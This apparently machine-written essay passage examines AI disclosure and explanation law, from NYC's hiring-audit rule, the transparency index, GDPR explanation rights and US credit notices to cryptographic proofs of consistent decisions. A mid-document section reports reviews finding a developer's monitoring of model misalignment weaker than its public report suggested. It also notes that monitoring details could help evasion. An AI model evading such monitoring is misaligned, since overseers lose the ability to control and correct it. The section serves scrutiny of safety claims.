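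The disclosures also did little to help job seekers. The students often ran out of time after clicking through 17 pages in search of a notice, or 19 in search of an audit. They found notices in website footers, in FAQs and among privacy policies. None of the 13 distinct audit reports explained its figures well enough to help someone decide whether to apply. Consumer Reports, the study's partner, concluded in *New Research* that job seekers cannot be expected to find or use these documents.

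Enforcement could have made up for some of this. The State Comptroller, New York's public auditor, examined the city's enforcement between July 2023 and June 2025, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the audit, published in December 2025, called the enforcement "ineffective" and criticized how the city handled complaints and checked compliance. The city's consumer and worker protection department had looked at 32 companies and flagged one problem. The Comptroller's staff looked at the same companies and found at least 17 instances of potential non-compliance, according to AI Audits USA.

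The word "potential" matters because the Comptroller's staff had to interpret the same vague scope as everyone else. Still, the gap between 1 and 17 makes it unlikely that honest exemptions explain all the missing audits. It also shows that public documents do little if the authority that receives complaints about them does not look closely. The department has since promised to enforce the law more actively.

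New York has a similar problem with its own systems. A later state audit, reported by City & State (2026), found that the city relies on its agencies to report which AI tools they use. A city spokesperson replied that the latest annual list contained a record number of tools. Because the list depends on self-reporting, it cannot show whether agencies are reporting more fully or just using more AI.

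### What model developers disclose

Local Law 144 covers organisations that use AI. For the companies that develop the largest models, the best long-running measure of transparency is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores each company on 100 indicators. These cover what went into a model, such as data, labour and computing power, as well as the model itself and how people use it. For the latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) scored 13 companies. They asked companies to report on their own practices, collected the information themselves for six that they could not score that way, and let companies respond before finalising the scores.

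The average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index rose from 37 out of 100 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 40 in 2025. These averages are not directly comparable because the method and the set of companies changed. In 2023, the researchers used only information that was already public. In 2024, they asked companies for reports, which prompted much of the new disclosure. In 2025, they revised the indicators for the first time and added companies such as xAI, which scored 14.

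Evidence about individual companies is more convincing. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* reports that Meta's score fell from 60 to 31 in a year, and Wan and colleagues found that Mistral lost more than two-thirds of its score. Some of this may still reflect the new indicators, but a few companies also stopped disclosing specific facts, which a change of method doesn't explain. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed the computing power, energy and carbon emissions of its training in 2024 but not in 2025, even though it remained one of the most open companies in the index.

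IBM scored 95, the highest score in the index's history. A company can evidently disclose nearly everything on the list despite commercial secrecy, although IBM may have less to lose than companies that compete to build the most advanced models. The three highest scorers all sell mainly to businesses. This may be partly because business customers can ask for documents before they sign a contract, while people using a free chatbot have no such leverage. Wan and colleagues do not expect market forces to improve disclosure on many of the most opaque topics, including training data and the effects of models after release. This counts against New and Castro's hope that market pressure will correct much of the problem, at least where customers can't see what they are missing.

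The index awards points for disclosing information, whatever that information shows, so a company could score well with a dangerous model. Companies often published test results without enough detail for anyone to repeat the tests, and none adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the tests. Readers need to know about that overlap to interpret the results, because a model that has seen the questions can do well on the test without being very capable.

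### What a redacted report leaves out

Developers also choose what to remove from the documents they publish. A few outsiders have been able to compare a public version with the original. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published a redacted *Risk Report* (2026) in August. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment (models pursuing aims their developers did not intend) as "low". In February the rating had been "very low". Anthropic let METR, a non-profit that tests advanced models, read the internal version.

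In METR's October assessment, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess that the risk was low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version led them to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, which someone who had read only that version could not have discovered.

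*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) also compares the public and private versions of the report's section on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. In public, Anthropic wrote that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In private, it put its central estimate just below two and considered it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published in November 2026, METR agreed that catastrophic risk was low but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. The public sentence matched Anthropic's central estimate but hid how close to two that estimate was and how uncertain.

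Both omissions made the public version more reassuring than the private one. They show that a redacted document can mislead careful readers even when every sentence in it is defensible. But one report, from a company that let reviewers in, is not enough to establish how common the problem is. Companies can also have good reasons to redact, since details of a monitoring system might help someone evade it.

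Confidential access avoids this problem but requires the public to trust the reviewers, who work on terms the company has agreed to. For the October review, Anthropic could have redacted any passage or blocked publication. It did neither, and Jurkovic and colleagues report that they changed none of their conclusions, but they had only the internal report. For the November review, METR also received extensive non-public data, and it had the right to reveal whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether its findings depended on the missing material. If a reviewer lacks that right, readers can't tell whether the company censored the review.

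Outside review cannot replace publication, though. The Next Web read the public report and judged that its most serious disclosure was one that most news coverage had not led with. Filters meant to stop Anthropic's models from helping anyone build a biological weapon had not run on 133 million chats with contractors. This disclosure came from the section on chemical and biological weapons, while Jurkovic and colleagues were reviewing the section on misalignment. Publication lets people the company did not choose examine everything outside the scope that reviewers agreed to.

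### What a disclosure law should require

This record supports disclosing information to people who can analyse it and act on it, and publishing a version that others can search for anything those people missed. It gives much less support to laws that rely on individuals to protect themselves by reading published documents. Notices are still useful, because people cannot contest a decision if they don't know that a system was involved. But no evidence from New York shows that notices or published audits reduced discrimination, and *Null Compliance* concludes that the law's design makes this impossible to measure.

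A better law would stop organisations from exempting themselves without telling anyone. Under the AI Act, a developer that decides its system is not high-risk, even though it falls in a listed area such as hiring, must still register it in an EU database. Steptoe notes that the 2026 amendments simplified the entry but kept the duty to register. If New York had a similar rule for employers, the 23 that told researchers they were exempt would have had to put that claim on record, where the city could check it. The European rule applies to developers, however, so the database will not generally show which private employers use a system.

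The law should also specify what organisations disclose. Code was not enough for the teachers' expert in Houston, and Amsterdam's second bias appeared in the model's results, not in its formula. For high-stakes decisions, regulators therefore need test results and error rates for different groups, with enough data to repeat the calculations. Regulators should publish the results in one place. If an organisation withholds something for good reason, an independent reviewer should be able to see it and tell the public whether it changes the conclusion.

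For the imaginary lender, this would mean telling applicants that a formula scores them and showing them the data it used. The lender would give the regulator the formula and the loan records, and publish approval and error rates for different groups. If one applicant found a stranger's missed payment in their file, the regulator could check how many other files had the same error.

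## The case for a right to an explanation

A refused loan applicant who is given a reason can work out what to do next. If a missed payment counted against them, they can object that the payment was someone else's. If the problem was debt, they can pay some of it off before applying again, and if it was their postcode, they can take the refusal to a lawyer. Without a reason, they can only submit the same application again. A regulator can use a lender's error rates to find out whether the lender treats one group worse than another, but an applicant can't use those figures to decide how to respond to a refusal.

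For most people, a disclosed formula is a poor substitute for an explanation, even if they can read it. A lender's model with 500 variables includes every factor that could lead to a refusal, but a rejected applicant needs to know which ones decided their own case.

The case also rests on what organisations owe the people they judge. Nannini's (2024) review of the scholarship on European law, *Habemus a Right to an Explanation*, reports the philosopher Kate Vredenburgh's argument that people have a fundamental interest in "informed self-advocacy" when they live under hierarchical systems they did not choose to join. They need explanations to represent their own interests, follow the rules and hold decision-makers to account. The argument fits public bodies best, but it fits credit scoring nearly as well, since few people can avoid being scored.

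Lawyers make a similar point about due process. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) quotes the legal scholar Margot Kaminski, who reads European data protection law as creating "a version of algorithmic due process", meaning an opportunity to be heard. A hearing is of little use to people who don't know what they have to answer. On this view, a lender owes reasons even to applicants it was right to refuse, because neither side can know whether an applicant has a good reply until the applicant has heard the reasons.

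Having to give reasons may also improve the rules used to make decisions. A lender that deducts points for applications sent after midnight would have to disclose that to applicants in a letter, and its managers might drop the rule instead.

Supporters disagree about how broad the right should be. Nannini cites Munch, Bjerring and Mainz, who think high-stakes decisions warrant an explanation but low-stakes ones may not. Jongepier and Keymolen argue that people should expect the same reasons from human and automated decision-makers, which would widen the right.

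### The dispute over the GDPR

For several years, scholars disagreed about whether European law already contained a right to an explanation. Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. An organisation may still make such a decision if a contract requires it, a law authorises it or the person explicitly consents. If the organisation relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person have a human intervene, state their point of view and contest the decision. Article 15(1)(h) lets people ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions.

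Neither article mentions a right to an explanation. The phrase "an explanation of the decision reached" appears only in Recital 71, which is part of the regulation's preamble, and recitals are not legally binding on their own.

In 2017, Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi argued that the GDPR created only a "right to be informed", which is narrower than a right to an explanation. As Nannini summarises their view, people could learn that an automated system existed and how it worked in general, but not why it made a particular decision. Detailed material such as source code would go to regulators and auditors. Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles replied that year that information about a system's logic is hardly "meaningful" unless it helps the person it concerns. They argued that the GDPR's binding articles, read with the safeguards they require, did create a right to an explanation.

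If Wachter and her colleagues were right, the imaginary lender could send every refused applicant the same page about how it scores loans, but if Selbst and Powles were right, it would have to address each application individually.

### A phone contract for ten euros a month

The Court of Justice's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) largely settled the question. The Court is the European Union's highest court and interprets EU law at the request of national courts. In this case, an Austrian mobile phone company had refused a €10-a-month contract to a woman identified as CK. The company relied on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria that rated her as not creditworthy enough.

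CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered Dun & Bradstreet to give her meaningful information about the logic involved. The company had only sent her a score and stated that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". It went to court, arguing that a trade secret excused it from telling her more. In October 2019 an Austrian federal court found that the company had broken the GDPR, and the ruling became final. CK then asked the city of Vienna to enforce it. The city refused, saying the company had done enough, although the company had sent her nothing more since the ruling.

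CK challenged the refusal in another court, the Administrative Court of Vienna, which appointed an expert to work out what the company had to tell her. The expert's list included the personal data the company had used, the mathematical formula, the value it had assigned to her on each factor, and the intervals within which different people received the same value. The expert also wanted a list of the scores that the same rule had produced in the six months before and after hers, so that CK could check this information.

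The Viennese court had a particular reason to want a check, because the information CK had received suggested that her credit standing was very good, yet the assessment behind the refusal had found her unable to afford €10 a month. She had apparently been given a description of a different calculation from the one used to refuse her.

### What the Court of Justice required

The Court of Justice began with the word "meaningful", whose sense varies between the regulation's official languages. The Dutch and Portuguese versions emphasize usefulness and the Romanian version relevance, while the English and German words can mean either intelligible or valuable. The judges decided that these meanings complement one another, so a company cannot choose to satisfy only the easiest one.

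The judges then considered the purpose of the right, which is to help people contest automated decisions under Article 22. People can't do so effectively without first understanding the reasons for a decision. The judges concluded that Article 15(1)(h) gives people "a genuine right to an explanation", which covers both how the mechanism works and the result it reached. They thereby adopted the practical case for explanations as an interpretation of binding law. They cited Recital 71 in support but based the right on the article.

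The company must explain, concisely and intelligibly, the "procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data. The person must be able to understand which of their data the company used. A generic page about credit scoring would meet neither requirement.

Disclosing the algorithm would not be enough either, because the judges held that neither a complex mathematical formula nor a detailed description of every step is concise and intelligible enough. Most of the expert's list was therefore the wrong answer to CK's request, although the judgment does not forbid a company from sending a formula as well. The weights of a neural network would not meet the judges' standard, but the imaginary lender's one-line formula might well do so if it came with the applicant's figures filled in and a sentence of commentary.

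Complexity does not excuse a company from explaining, which raises the question of whether companies may use models they cannot explain. The judges did not rule out any kind of model, but Selbst and Powles had suggested that the GDPR makes it unlawful to use unexplainable ones for these decisions. *Understanding Right to Explanation and Automated Decision-Making* (Douglas, 2025) would restrict fully automated decisions to interpretable models, because Douglas doubts that explanations of complex models are accurate enough to support an appeal.

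They did suggest that the Viennese court could find it sufficient for the company to tell CK how far a change in her data would have led to a different result, which is known as a counterfactual explanation.

### Disclosure and explanation as separate duties

The judgment separates transparency from explainability in substance, because CK's various demands fell under different rules. It does not separate them by name, because it uses the word "transparency" for the requirement that information be easy to understand.

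| What CK wanted | Who receives it | Kind of duty |
|---|---|---|
| Her personal data, including the credit profile the phone company had relied on | CK | Disclosure, under the opening words of Article 15(1) |
| How the company got from those data to the result | CK | Explanation, under Article 15(1)(h) |
| Information that the company says is a trade secret or another person's data | A data protection authority or court, which decides how much CK may see | Disclosure to an overseer |

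A country can require transparency without granting a right to an explanation. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), India's data protection act entitles people to a summary of their data and of what an organisation does with that data, but not to any information about a decision.

Austrian law had generally denied people access to their data where that access would compromise a trade secret. The Court of Justice held that the GDPR rules out such a blanket exclusion. A company that claims secrecy must now show the material to an authority or court, which weighs the interests case by case and can release all of it, part of it or none. Dun & Bradstreet could therefore keep its formula from CK only if an authority or court found that the balance favoured secrecy.

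The ruling is less helpful on the problem that worried the Viennese court, whether the explanation was true. CK can use the ordinary right of access to check her personal data and demand the actual profile. If the profile differs from the score the company sent her, the company must explain the difference. But the judges did not give CK a right to everything she would need to verify the explanation herself, such as the other people's scores on the expert's list.

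In the loan example, this would let the applicant discover the stranger's missed payment, because that is an error in their own data, but not a fourth term that the lender had left out of its letter. The lender would be breaking the law by not explaining the procedure it actually applied, but the applicant would have no way to know. An authority could find out, because Article 58 lets it demand all the information it needs for its work, so the individual's right to a true explanation depends on the authority's access to the system.

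CK's experience is a reason for caution about how much the right achieves, because few people would pursue a dispute over a phone contract for as long as she did. The data protection authority sided with her, and so did a court, in a final ruling in 2019. More than five years later, the Court of Justice was still explaining what the company had to tell her. According to its press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the national court then had to finish the case.

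### Decisions with a human in them

The GDPR right covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, which leaves a large gap. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* reports that many scholars doubted the right's value for this reason. If a loan officer looks at the score of 500, considers the file and refuses the loan, the applicant may have no claim under Article 15(1)(h).

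The Court of Justice had already narrowed this gap in December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. It held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if another company draws strongly on the score in its own decision. Without this ruling, a credit agency could have said that it only supplied a number, and the bank could have said that a person made the decision. But the ruling does not cover someone who uses a score as one consideration among several, which is how many public bodies and employers say they use these systems.

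Article 86 of the AI Act addresses these mixed decisions. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86* page, a person can ask for an explanation if an operator based a decision on output from a high-risk system listed in the Act's Annex III, such as a credit-scoring system. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must consider that it harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. They do not have to prove the harm before asking.

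The request goes to the operator, so CK would have written to the phone company rather than Dun & Bradstreet. The operator must give "clear and meaningful explanations of the role of the AI system" in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. The imaginary lender would have to tell the applicant how much weight the score had, whether the loan officer could overrule it, and what else counted.

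The article does not cover systems for managing critical infrastructure such as power and water, and other EU or national laws can restrict it. It also applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right, so the GDPR applies instead to fully automated decisions.

The EU's revised Consumer Credit Directive, which member states had to apply from 20 November 2026, gives borrowers a right to an explanation whenever a credit assessment involves automated processing of their data, even if a person makes the final decision. Article 86 may therefore add little for an ordinary borrower. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (2026) treats the GDPR's similar wording as an important guide to what the directive requires, but notes that not everyone agrees. If it is right, the *Dun & Bradstreet* judgment will affect how lenders explain a wide range of credit decisions, not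 only fully automated refusals.

### A right with nothing to apply to

It is hard to say whether Article 86 is in force. The Act generally applied from 2 August 2026, and artificialintelligenceact.eu gives that date for this article. The European Union delayed the duties for listed high-risk uses until December 2027 by postponing Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III. But Article 86 is among the remedies in Chapter IX, according to the European Commission's *Article 86* page, which follows the amended text. The amendment did not change the article's wording or date.

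But the right covers only high-risk systems, and Article 6 (Chapter III, Section 1) determines which systems are high-risk. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* lists the classification rules among those the amendment postponed. On the face of it, the right has applied since August, although the legal category of high-risk systems does not yet exist.

Officials anticipated this while the amendment was still a proposal. According to a Council of the EU document from that time, as long as Section 1 does not apply, Article 6 does not apply either, so no system has the status that the right in Article 86 depends on. The proposal would have allowed the Commission to bring the rules in earlier, whereas the final text fixes the date, but both postpone Section 1, so the same reasoning applies to the final text.

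A claimant could argue the opposite. Article 86 refers to systems "listed in Annex III", and anyone can already read that list. Missing standards and authorities prompted the delay, but a lender needs neither to tell an applicant why it refused a loan. The legislators also changed dozens of other articles and could have postponed this one explicitly. Still, Annex III alone does not settle which systems are high-risk, because Article 6 exempts some listed systems that pose no significant risk. The Council document's reading is therefore stronger, but it is not binding, and a court could decide otherwise. Until one does, people should not count on Article 86 before December 2027.

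Many applicants will have to wait longer because, under the amended Article 111, the Act applies to operators of high-risk systems already on the market before that date only if the design later changes significantly. A bank that keeps its 2026 scoring model unchanged could therefore stay outside Article 86 indefinitely. Public authorities, however, have until August 2030 to comply. The GDPR has no exemption for old systems, which is another reason *Dun & Bradstreet* matters more to most applicants for now.

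*Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), by the European consumer organisation BEUC, asks the EU for guidelines on how Article 86 fits with the GDPR. BEUC also wants operators to offer explanations without waiting for a request, and to make them good enough for people to recognise a breach of their rights and complain about it.

### Refused credit in the United States

American lenders have had to give reasons for refusing credit since the 1970s. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, a lender must normally notify an applicant of its decision within 30 days of receiving a completed application. If it refuses, it must either state the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant that they can ask for them. It can't just say that the applicant fell short of its internal standards or failed to reach a qualifying score, so "you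 scored 500 and needed 560" would not be enough.

| | GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | AI Act, Article 86 | Equal Credit Opportunity Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions covered | Solely automated ones with significant effects | Significant ones based on a listed high-risk system, even if a person decides | Refusals of credit and similar decisions, by people or machines |
| Who must answer | Whoever controls the data, including a scoring company | The operator | The lender |
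| What the person gets | The procedure and principles applied to their data | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | The specific principal reasons |
| What triggers it | A request | A request | The refusal itself |

The American duty is narrower than the European rights because it covers only credit, but it is simpler for applicants to use. They don't have to show that a machine was involved or know that the right exists.

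American law also requires less. The official interpretation of Regulation B lets a lender write "length of residence" without adding that the residence was too short. The lender must name the factors it actually used, even if the applicant can't see how they relate to repaying a loan. The lender with the midnight rule would therefore have to give the time of the application as a reason but would not have to justify using it, although discrimination law may require that.

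Regulation B's interpretation also shows how much freedom a lender has in choosing the "principal" reasons. It describes two acceptable methods, among others. The lender can compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average among people who only just passed, or with the average among all applicants. Suppose those averages were as follows:

| Factor | This applicant | Average, just passed | Shortfall | Average, all applicants | Shortfall |
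|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debt-to-income ratio | −80 | −70 | 10 | −50 | 30 |
| Years employed | +20 | +50 | 30 | +30 | 10 |
| Missed payments | −40 | −20 | 20 | −10 | 30 |

The main reason for the refusal depends on whom the applicant is compared with. It is a short time in the job if the comparison is with people who only just passed. If the comparison is with all applicants, it is debt and the missed payment, and employment hardly matters. A letter giving either explanation would be accurate, but the applicant would do different things depending on which one arrived.

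In 2022 and 2023, the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau issued circulars stating that a lender can't use a complex algorithm as an excuse for giving vague or inaccurate reasons for denying credit. The circulars only interpret existing law, and the Bureau can withdraw them without asking Congress. Lenders would still have to give specific reasons, because the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B require it.

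### Which counterfactual the lender should give

Counterfactuals seem to avoid the problem of ranking reasons, because each one states a fact about the formula. For the refused applicant, lowering the debt-to-income ratio from 0.40 to 0.10 adds 60 points:

600 − 200 × 0.10 + 10 × 2 − 40 × 1 = 560

Removing the missed payment and adding two years of employment has the same effect:

600 − 200 × 0.40 + 10 × 4 − 40 × 0 = 560

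Both statements are true, and the lender has to choose one or give both. Computer scientists often look for the smallest change that would reverse the decision, but comparing changes in debt, years and missed payments requires a common unit. Suppose the lender assumes that cutting the debt ratio by 0.10 is as hard as staying one more year in the job. Closing the 60-point gap then takes three units of effort through debt alone and six through employment alone, so the lender would recommend paying off debt. For someone whose debts are mostly a long mortgage, cutting the ratio by 0.10 might be as hard as staying another four years. Closing the gap through debt would then take twelve units and employment would still take six, so the lender would recommend staying in the job. The formula is the same for both people, but the lender can't know how hard each change is for them without knowing about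 their lives.

The applicant could try to follow the debt counterfactual, but it would be hard. A person who earns 2,000 a month and spends 800 of it on debts would have to cut that to 200. The other counterfactual is useless as advice if the missed payment really happened, because nobody can go back and pay on time. A mixed route might be more realistic. If the applicant stayed two more years in the job and brought the ratio down to 0.20, they would also reach 560, even with the missed payment on file.

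For someone who wants to contest the decision, the second counterfactual is more useful than the first. If the missed payment was a stranger's, a letter that mentions only debt would be true and practical but harmful, because the applicant might spend years paying off loans without learning of the error. The second counterfactual would alert them to the error and show that correcting the record would not be enough on its own.

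The lender should therefore start by listing the data it used and the effect of each item, which in this case takes three lines. It should then describe at least one route to approval that the applicant could realistically follow, and say that its formula may change before then. A lender using 500 variables would have to choose which to list, but it should still name any record that strongly affected the decision and could be wrong. The *Dun & Bradstreet* judgment supports this approach. The Court of Justice allowed companies to explain a decision by showing how different data would have changed the result, but it also required that people understand which of their data the company used. A letter that said only "reduce your debts to 10% of your income" would leave out two of the three items.

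## The case for proving that one procedure was applied to everyone

The information that Dun & Bradstreet Austria sent CK about her score did not seem to match the refusal it was meant to explain. Before anyone could judge whether the company's rule was fair, they had to find out which rule it had used. Kroll and colleagues argue that, as a baseline for governing automated decisions, people should know that the operator applied the same rule to everyone and did not design it to disadvantage them personally. An operator can prove that it applied the same rule to everyone without publishing the rule.

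The full standard in "Accountable Algorithms" has four parts. The operator must use the same policy for every decision, and must fix and record that policy before knowing whose cases it will decide. Anyone with the policy and the inputs must be able to reproduce the decision. If chance plays a part, nobody with an interest in the outcome may control the draw.

Kroll and colleagues derive the standard from due process under the Fourteenth Amendment to the US Constitution. Due process includes the chance to contest a decision, which the teachers in Houston relied on, but it also requires rules to be general. In *Marchant v. Pennsylvania Railroad* (1894), the Supreme Court found that a woman had received due process because the courts had measured her rights by "general provisions of law applicable to all those in like condition". A hearing does little to protect the person who asked for it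 if an official can rewrite the rule for that person. The amendment binds public authorities, so the argument applies to private lenders only by analogy.

### The loan, step by step

Suppose the imaginary lender wants to keep its formula secret but prove that it used it. Before taking any applications, it puts the formula and the cut-off of 560 in a file and adds a long random number, called an opening key. It then runs both through a hash function, a public procedure that turns any file into a short code:

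A = hash(formula and cut-off, key A)

The lender publishes A somewhere with a reliable date, such as a newspaper. This is the cryptographic commitment, which Kroll and colleagues compare to a sealed envelope. Nobody can work out the formula from A, and the lender cannot find a different file that produces the same code. If the lender later raised the penalty for a missed payment from 40 points to 50, the new file would not match A.

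When the application arrives, the lender commits to the data in the same way:

B = hash(debt ratio 40%, 2 years employed, 1 missed payment, key B)

The key matters because the data are easy to guess. If the ratio is a whole percentage from 0 to 100, employment runs from 0 to 40 years and missed payments from 0 to 10, there are only 45,551 possible files. Without a key, anyone with a laptop could hash them all and find the one that produces B.

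The lender then runs the formula, gets 500, refuses the loan and commits to the outcome as C. It also issues a zero-knowledge proof that it knows the rule committed to in A and the data committed to in B, and that applying the rule to the data gives the outcome in C. The applicant or an auditor runs a public checking program on the three codes and the proof. If the lender also hands over the keys to B and C, the applicant can confirm which data went in. Two applicants who compare letters and find the same A know that the lender judged them by the same rule.

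It may seem odd that a proof can be convincing without revealing the formula. One common method starts by breaking the calculation into small pieces of arithmetic, preferably in whole numbers:

600 − 2 × 40 + 10 × 2 − 40 × 1 = 500

The lender's software lists every intermediate value (80, 20, 40, 500 and the result of comparing 500 with 560) and encodes the list so that one false value would cause contradictions in a great many places. The checking program inspects a few places that the lender could not predict when it encoded the list, and extra random numbers hide the real values. A false list could pass by luck, but *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) calculates the chance of that error as about 1 in 10³¹ for a recent proof system. The design of the whole procedure also needs checking, and researchers who later analysed Kroll's protocol proposed two fixes and verified them by machine.

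If the applicant sues, a court can order the lender to open A, then hash the file and check that the result matches the published code. If the lender claimed to have lost the key, the court would know that it had misbehaved but not how. Kroll and colleagues suggest that the court could then assume the missing file would have hurt the lender's case, as American courts sometimes do when a party destroys evidence. The zero-knowledge proofs make a lost key less likely to matter, because the lender could not have produced them without a working rule behind A.

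Kroll and colleagues describe this as oversight through partial transparency, because it ties the facts an operator discloses to the ones it keeps secret. The approach would also help regulators who approve systems in advance. Many American jurisdictions require voting software to pass certification, yet officials have often used updated, uncertified versions to get bug fixes or new features. Outsiders could have detected the switch from a published commitment to the certified version and a proof for each result.

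### A lottery that nobody can steer

Random selection makes favouritism easier to hide, because an official can rerun a draw until a friend wins. Kroll and colleagues use the example of the Diversity Visa Lottery, in which the US State Department awards 50,000 permanent resident visas a year to people from countries that send relatively few immigrants. The department sorts entrants into six regions, ranks each region's entrants at random and takes as many from the top as a formula allows. Officials then screen the winners.

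In the 2012 lottery, the department first announced incorrect results because of programming errors and lax management. Some entrants also suspect the US government of choosing people it favours. That suspicion can endanger winners, whose neighbours or governments may take a visa as evidence that they secretly worked with American agencies.

Full disclosure would not have solved this. Many entrants do not want anyone to know they applied. The department could publish record numbers instead of names, but an official could then assign a winning number to a friend after the draw. The software also appeared to take its random numbers from the computer's operating system, so nobody could repeat the draw and get the same order.

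The proposed remedy starts with a seed, a single number from which a program calculates all its random choices. The same seed always produces the same order, so the draw can be repeated. The department picks a secret number and commits to it before accepting applications. A public ceremony later produces another number, perhaps by drawing balls from a machine, and the program combines the two.

If both numbers have one digit and the seed is the last digit of their sum, a department that committed to 7 gets a seed of 2 when the ceremony produces 5. The department could not have picked 7 to get that result, because neither it nor the people running the ceremony knew the other's number. The seed is random as long as at least one of the numbers is. The program also uses each entrant's application to calculate their place in the order, so officials cannot change the winners by rearranging the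 files.

At the end, the department publishes a zero-knowledge proof that the committed program, run on the committed applications and the seed, gave the announced results. An entrant can check the proof without learning who else applied.

The department could still add invented entrants and later give a winning place to someone. Kroll and colleagues concede that ruling this out is harder and point to methods from electronic voting. Physical draws can also go wrong, as in the American draft lottery of 1969, which favoured some birth months over others. An overseer still has to check that the committed program follows the statute, because if it had contained the errors of 2012, the department could have issued a valid proof of the wrong result.

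### What a valid proof misses

The same is true of the lender. A proof establishes only how a rule, some data and an outcome are related, and many other things can go wrong.

| What went wrong | Would the proofs expose it? |
|---|---|
| An employee refused an applicant who scored 570 | Yes, because the lender cannot produce a valid proof of that refusal |
| The lender raised the penalty for missed payments after seeing the applications | Yes, because the new rule does not match A |
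| The manager's nephew got a loan with a score of 520 | Only if someone compares the loans on the lender's books with its proofs |
| The applicant's file contained a stranger's missed payment | No, but the applicant can see the error with the key to B |
| The program had a bug from the start | No |
| The rule took 100 points off everyone from one postcode | No, unless the lender must also prove that the rule ignores postcodes |

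A proof of this kind would not have ruled out the typing errors and code faults that worried the Houston judge. SAS could have proved that its secret program produced every teacher's score, and every score could still have been wrong. A teacher with the key to their own data could at least have checked it for typing errors. CK would have gained more, because a proof tied to the decision to refuse her would have shown whether that decision was based on the score the company described to her.

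The rule itself could contain favouritism. A lender might write an exception for the nephew into the file before committing to it, and approving him would then follow the rule. The exception would not have to name him. Kroll and colleagues note that a postcode, gender and birth month together can be enough to single out one person.

Their answer is for the lender to prove more about its secret rule. A regulator could publish a test program, and the lender could prove that the rule passes. The test might establish that the rule uses only the debt ratio, years employed and missed payments, or that changing an applicant's gender would not change the score. Such tests are useful against crude discrimination and hidden exceptions, but they do not deal with proxies, such as years employed as a stand-in for age.

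Secrecy is also a bigger problem for governments than for lenders. *Public Accountability vs. Secret Laws* proposes similar cryptography for cases where even the rules on government access to encrypted data are secret. The public could check that officials had followed the rules and had not back-dated their records, but citizens still could not argue against rules they could not read.

New and Castro's weaker version of procedural regularity doesn't require this cryptography, but outsiders must trust that the operator applied its algorithm consistently. The operator also studies the outputs, which can reveal problems that Kroll's proofs miss, such as the second bias in Amsterdam's model. An operator could do both. A lender that proved its consistency without checking its approval rates would have little idea whom its rule was hurting.

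### Proofs for machine learning

The loan formula takes three multiplications. A large language model, the kind behind chatbots, performs billions to produce each token (a word or part of a word). For years, this made proofs about such models impractical. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute summarized early work on zero-knowledge proofs for machine learning that had not gone beyond logistic regression, which adds up weighted factors much as the loan formula does.

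By 2024, a system called zkLLM could produce a proof for a language model's response in under fifteen minutes, for models with up to 13 billion parameters (the learned numbers that determine a model's behaviour). When *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) tested zkLLM on a model with 7 billion parameters, a proof took 388 seconds to produce and about two seconds to check. *NanoZK* (2026) instead makes a separate proof for each layer of a model, so that many computers can work at once.

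Two systems from late 2026 go much further. Solberg's Sable proves responses from models with about 30 billion parameters on a single graphics card. *Anthropic's Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes FlashProve, with which a company can commit to a model and then prove that a response came from it. Its purpose is to let users detect a cheaper model that someone has substituted for the one they paid for, and Anthropic thinks such proofs could also help verify compliance with limits on the pace of AI development. Solberg gives figures for both systems:

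| System | Parameters | Proving speed | Proof size | Hides the model's parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | 7 billion | 388 seconds for one run | 0.18 MB | Yes |
| Sable | 32 billion | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens | 141 MB | No |
| FlashProve | 401 billion, of which each token uses about 16 billion | 111 tokens a second, in batches | 19 MB | Yes |

The tests used different hardware and text lengths, so the rows are only roughly comparable. A Sable proof takes 41 to 50 times as long as the response itself, and Pogorelec (2026) gives an overhead of 70 to 95 times for FlashProve in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*. Even so, cost no longer rules out proofs for individual decisions. Solberg puts the price of a Sable proof at 6.4 cents for 4,096 tokens, which is too much to add to every chatbot reply but very little to add to a mortgage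 decision.

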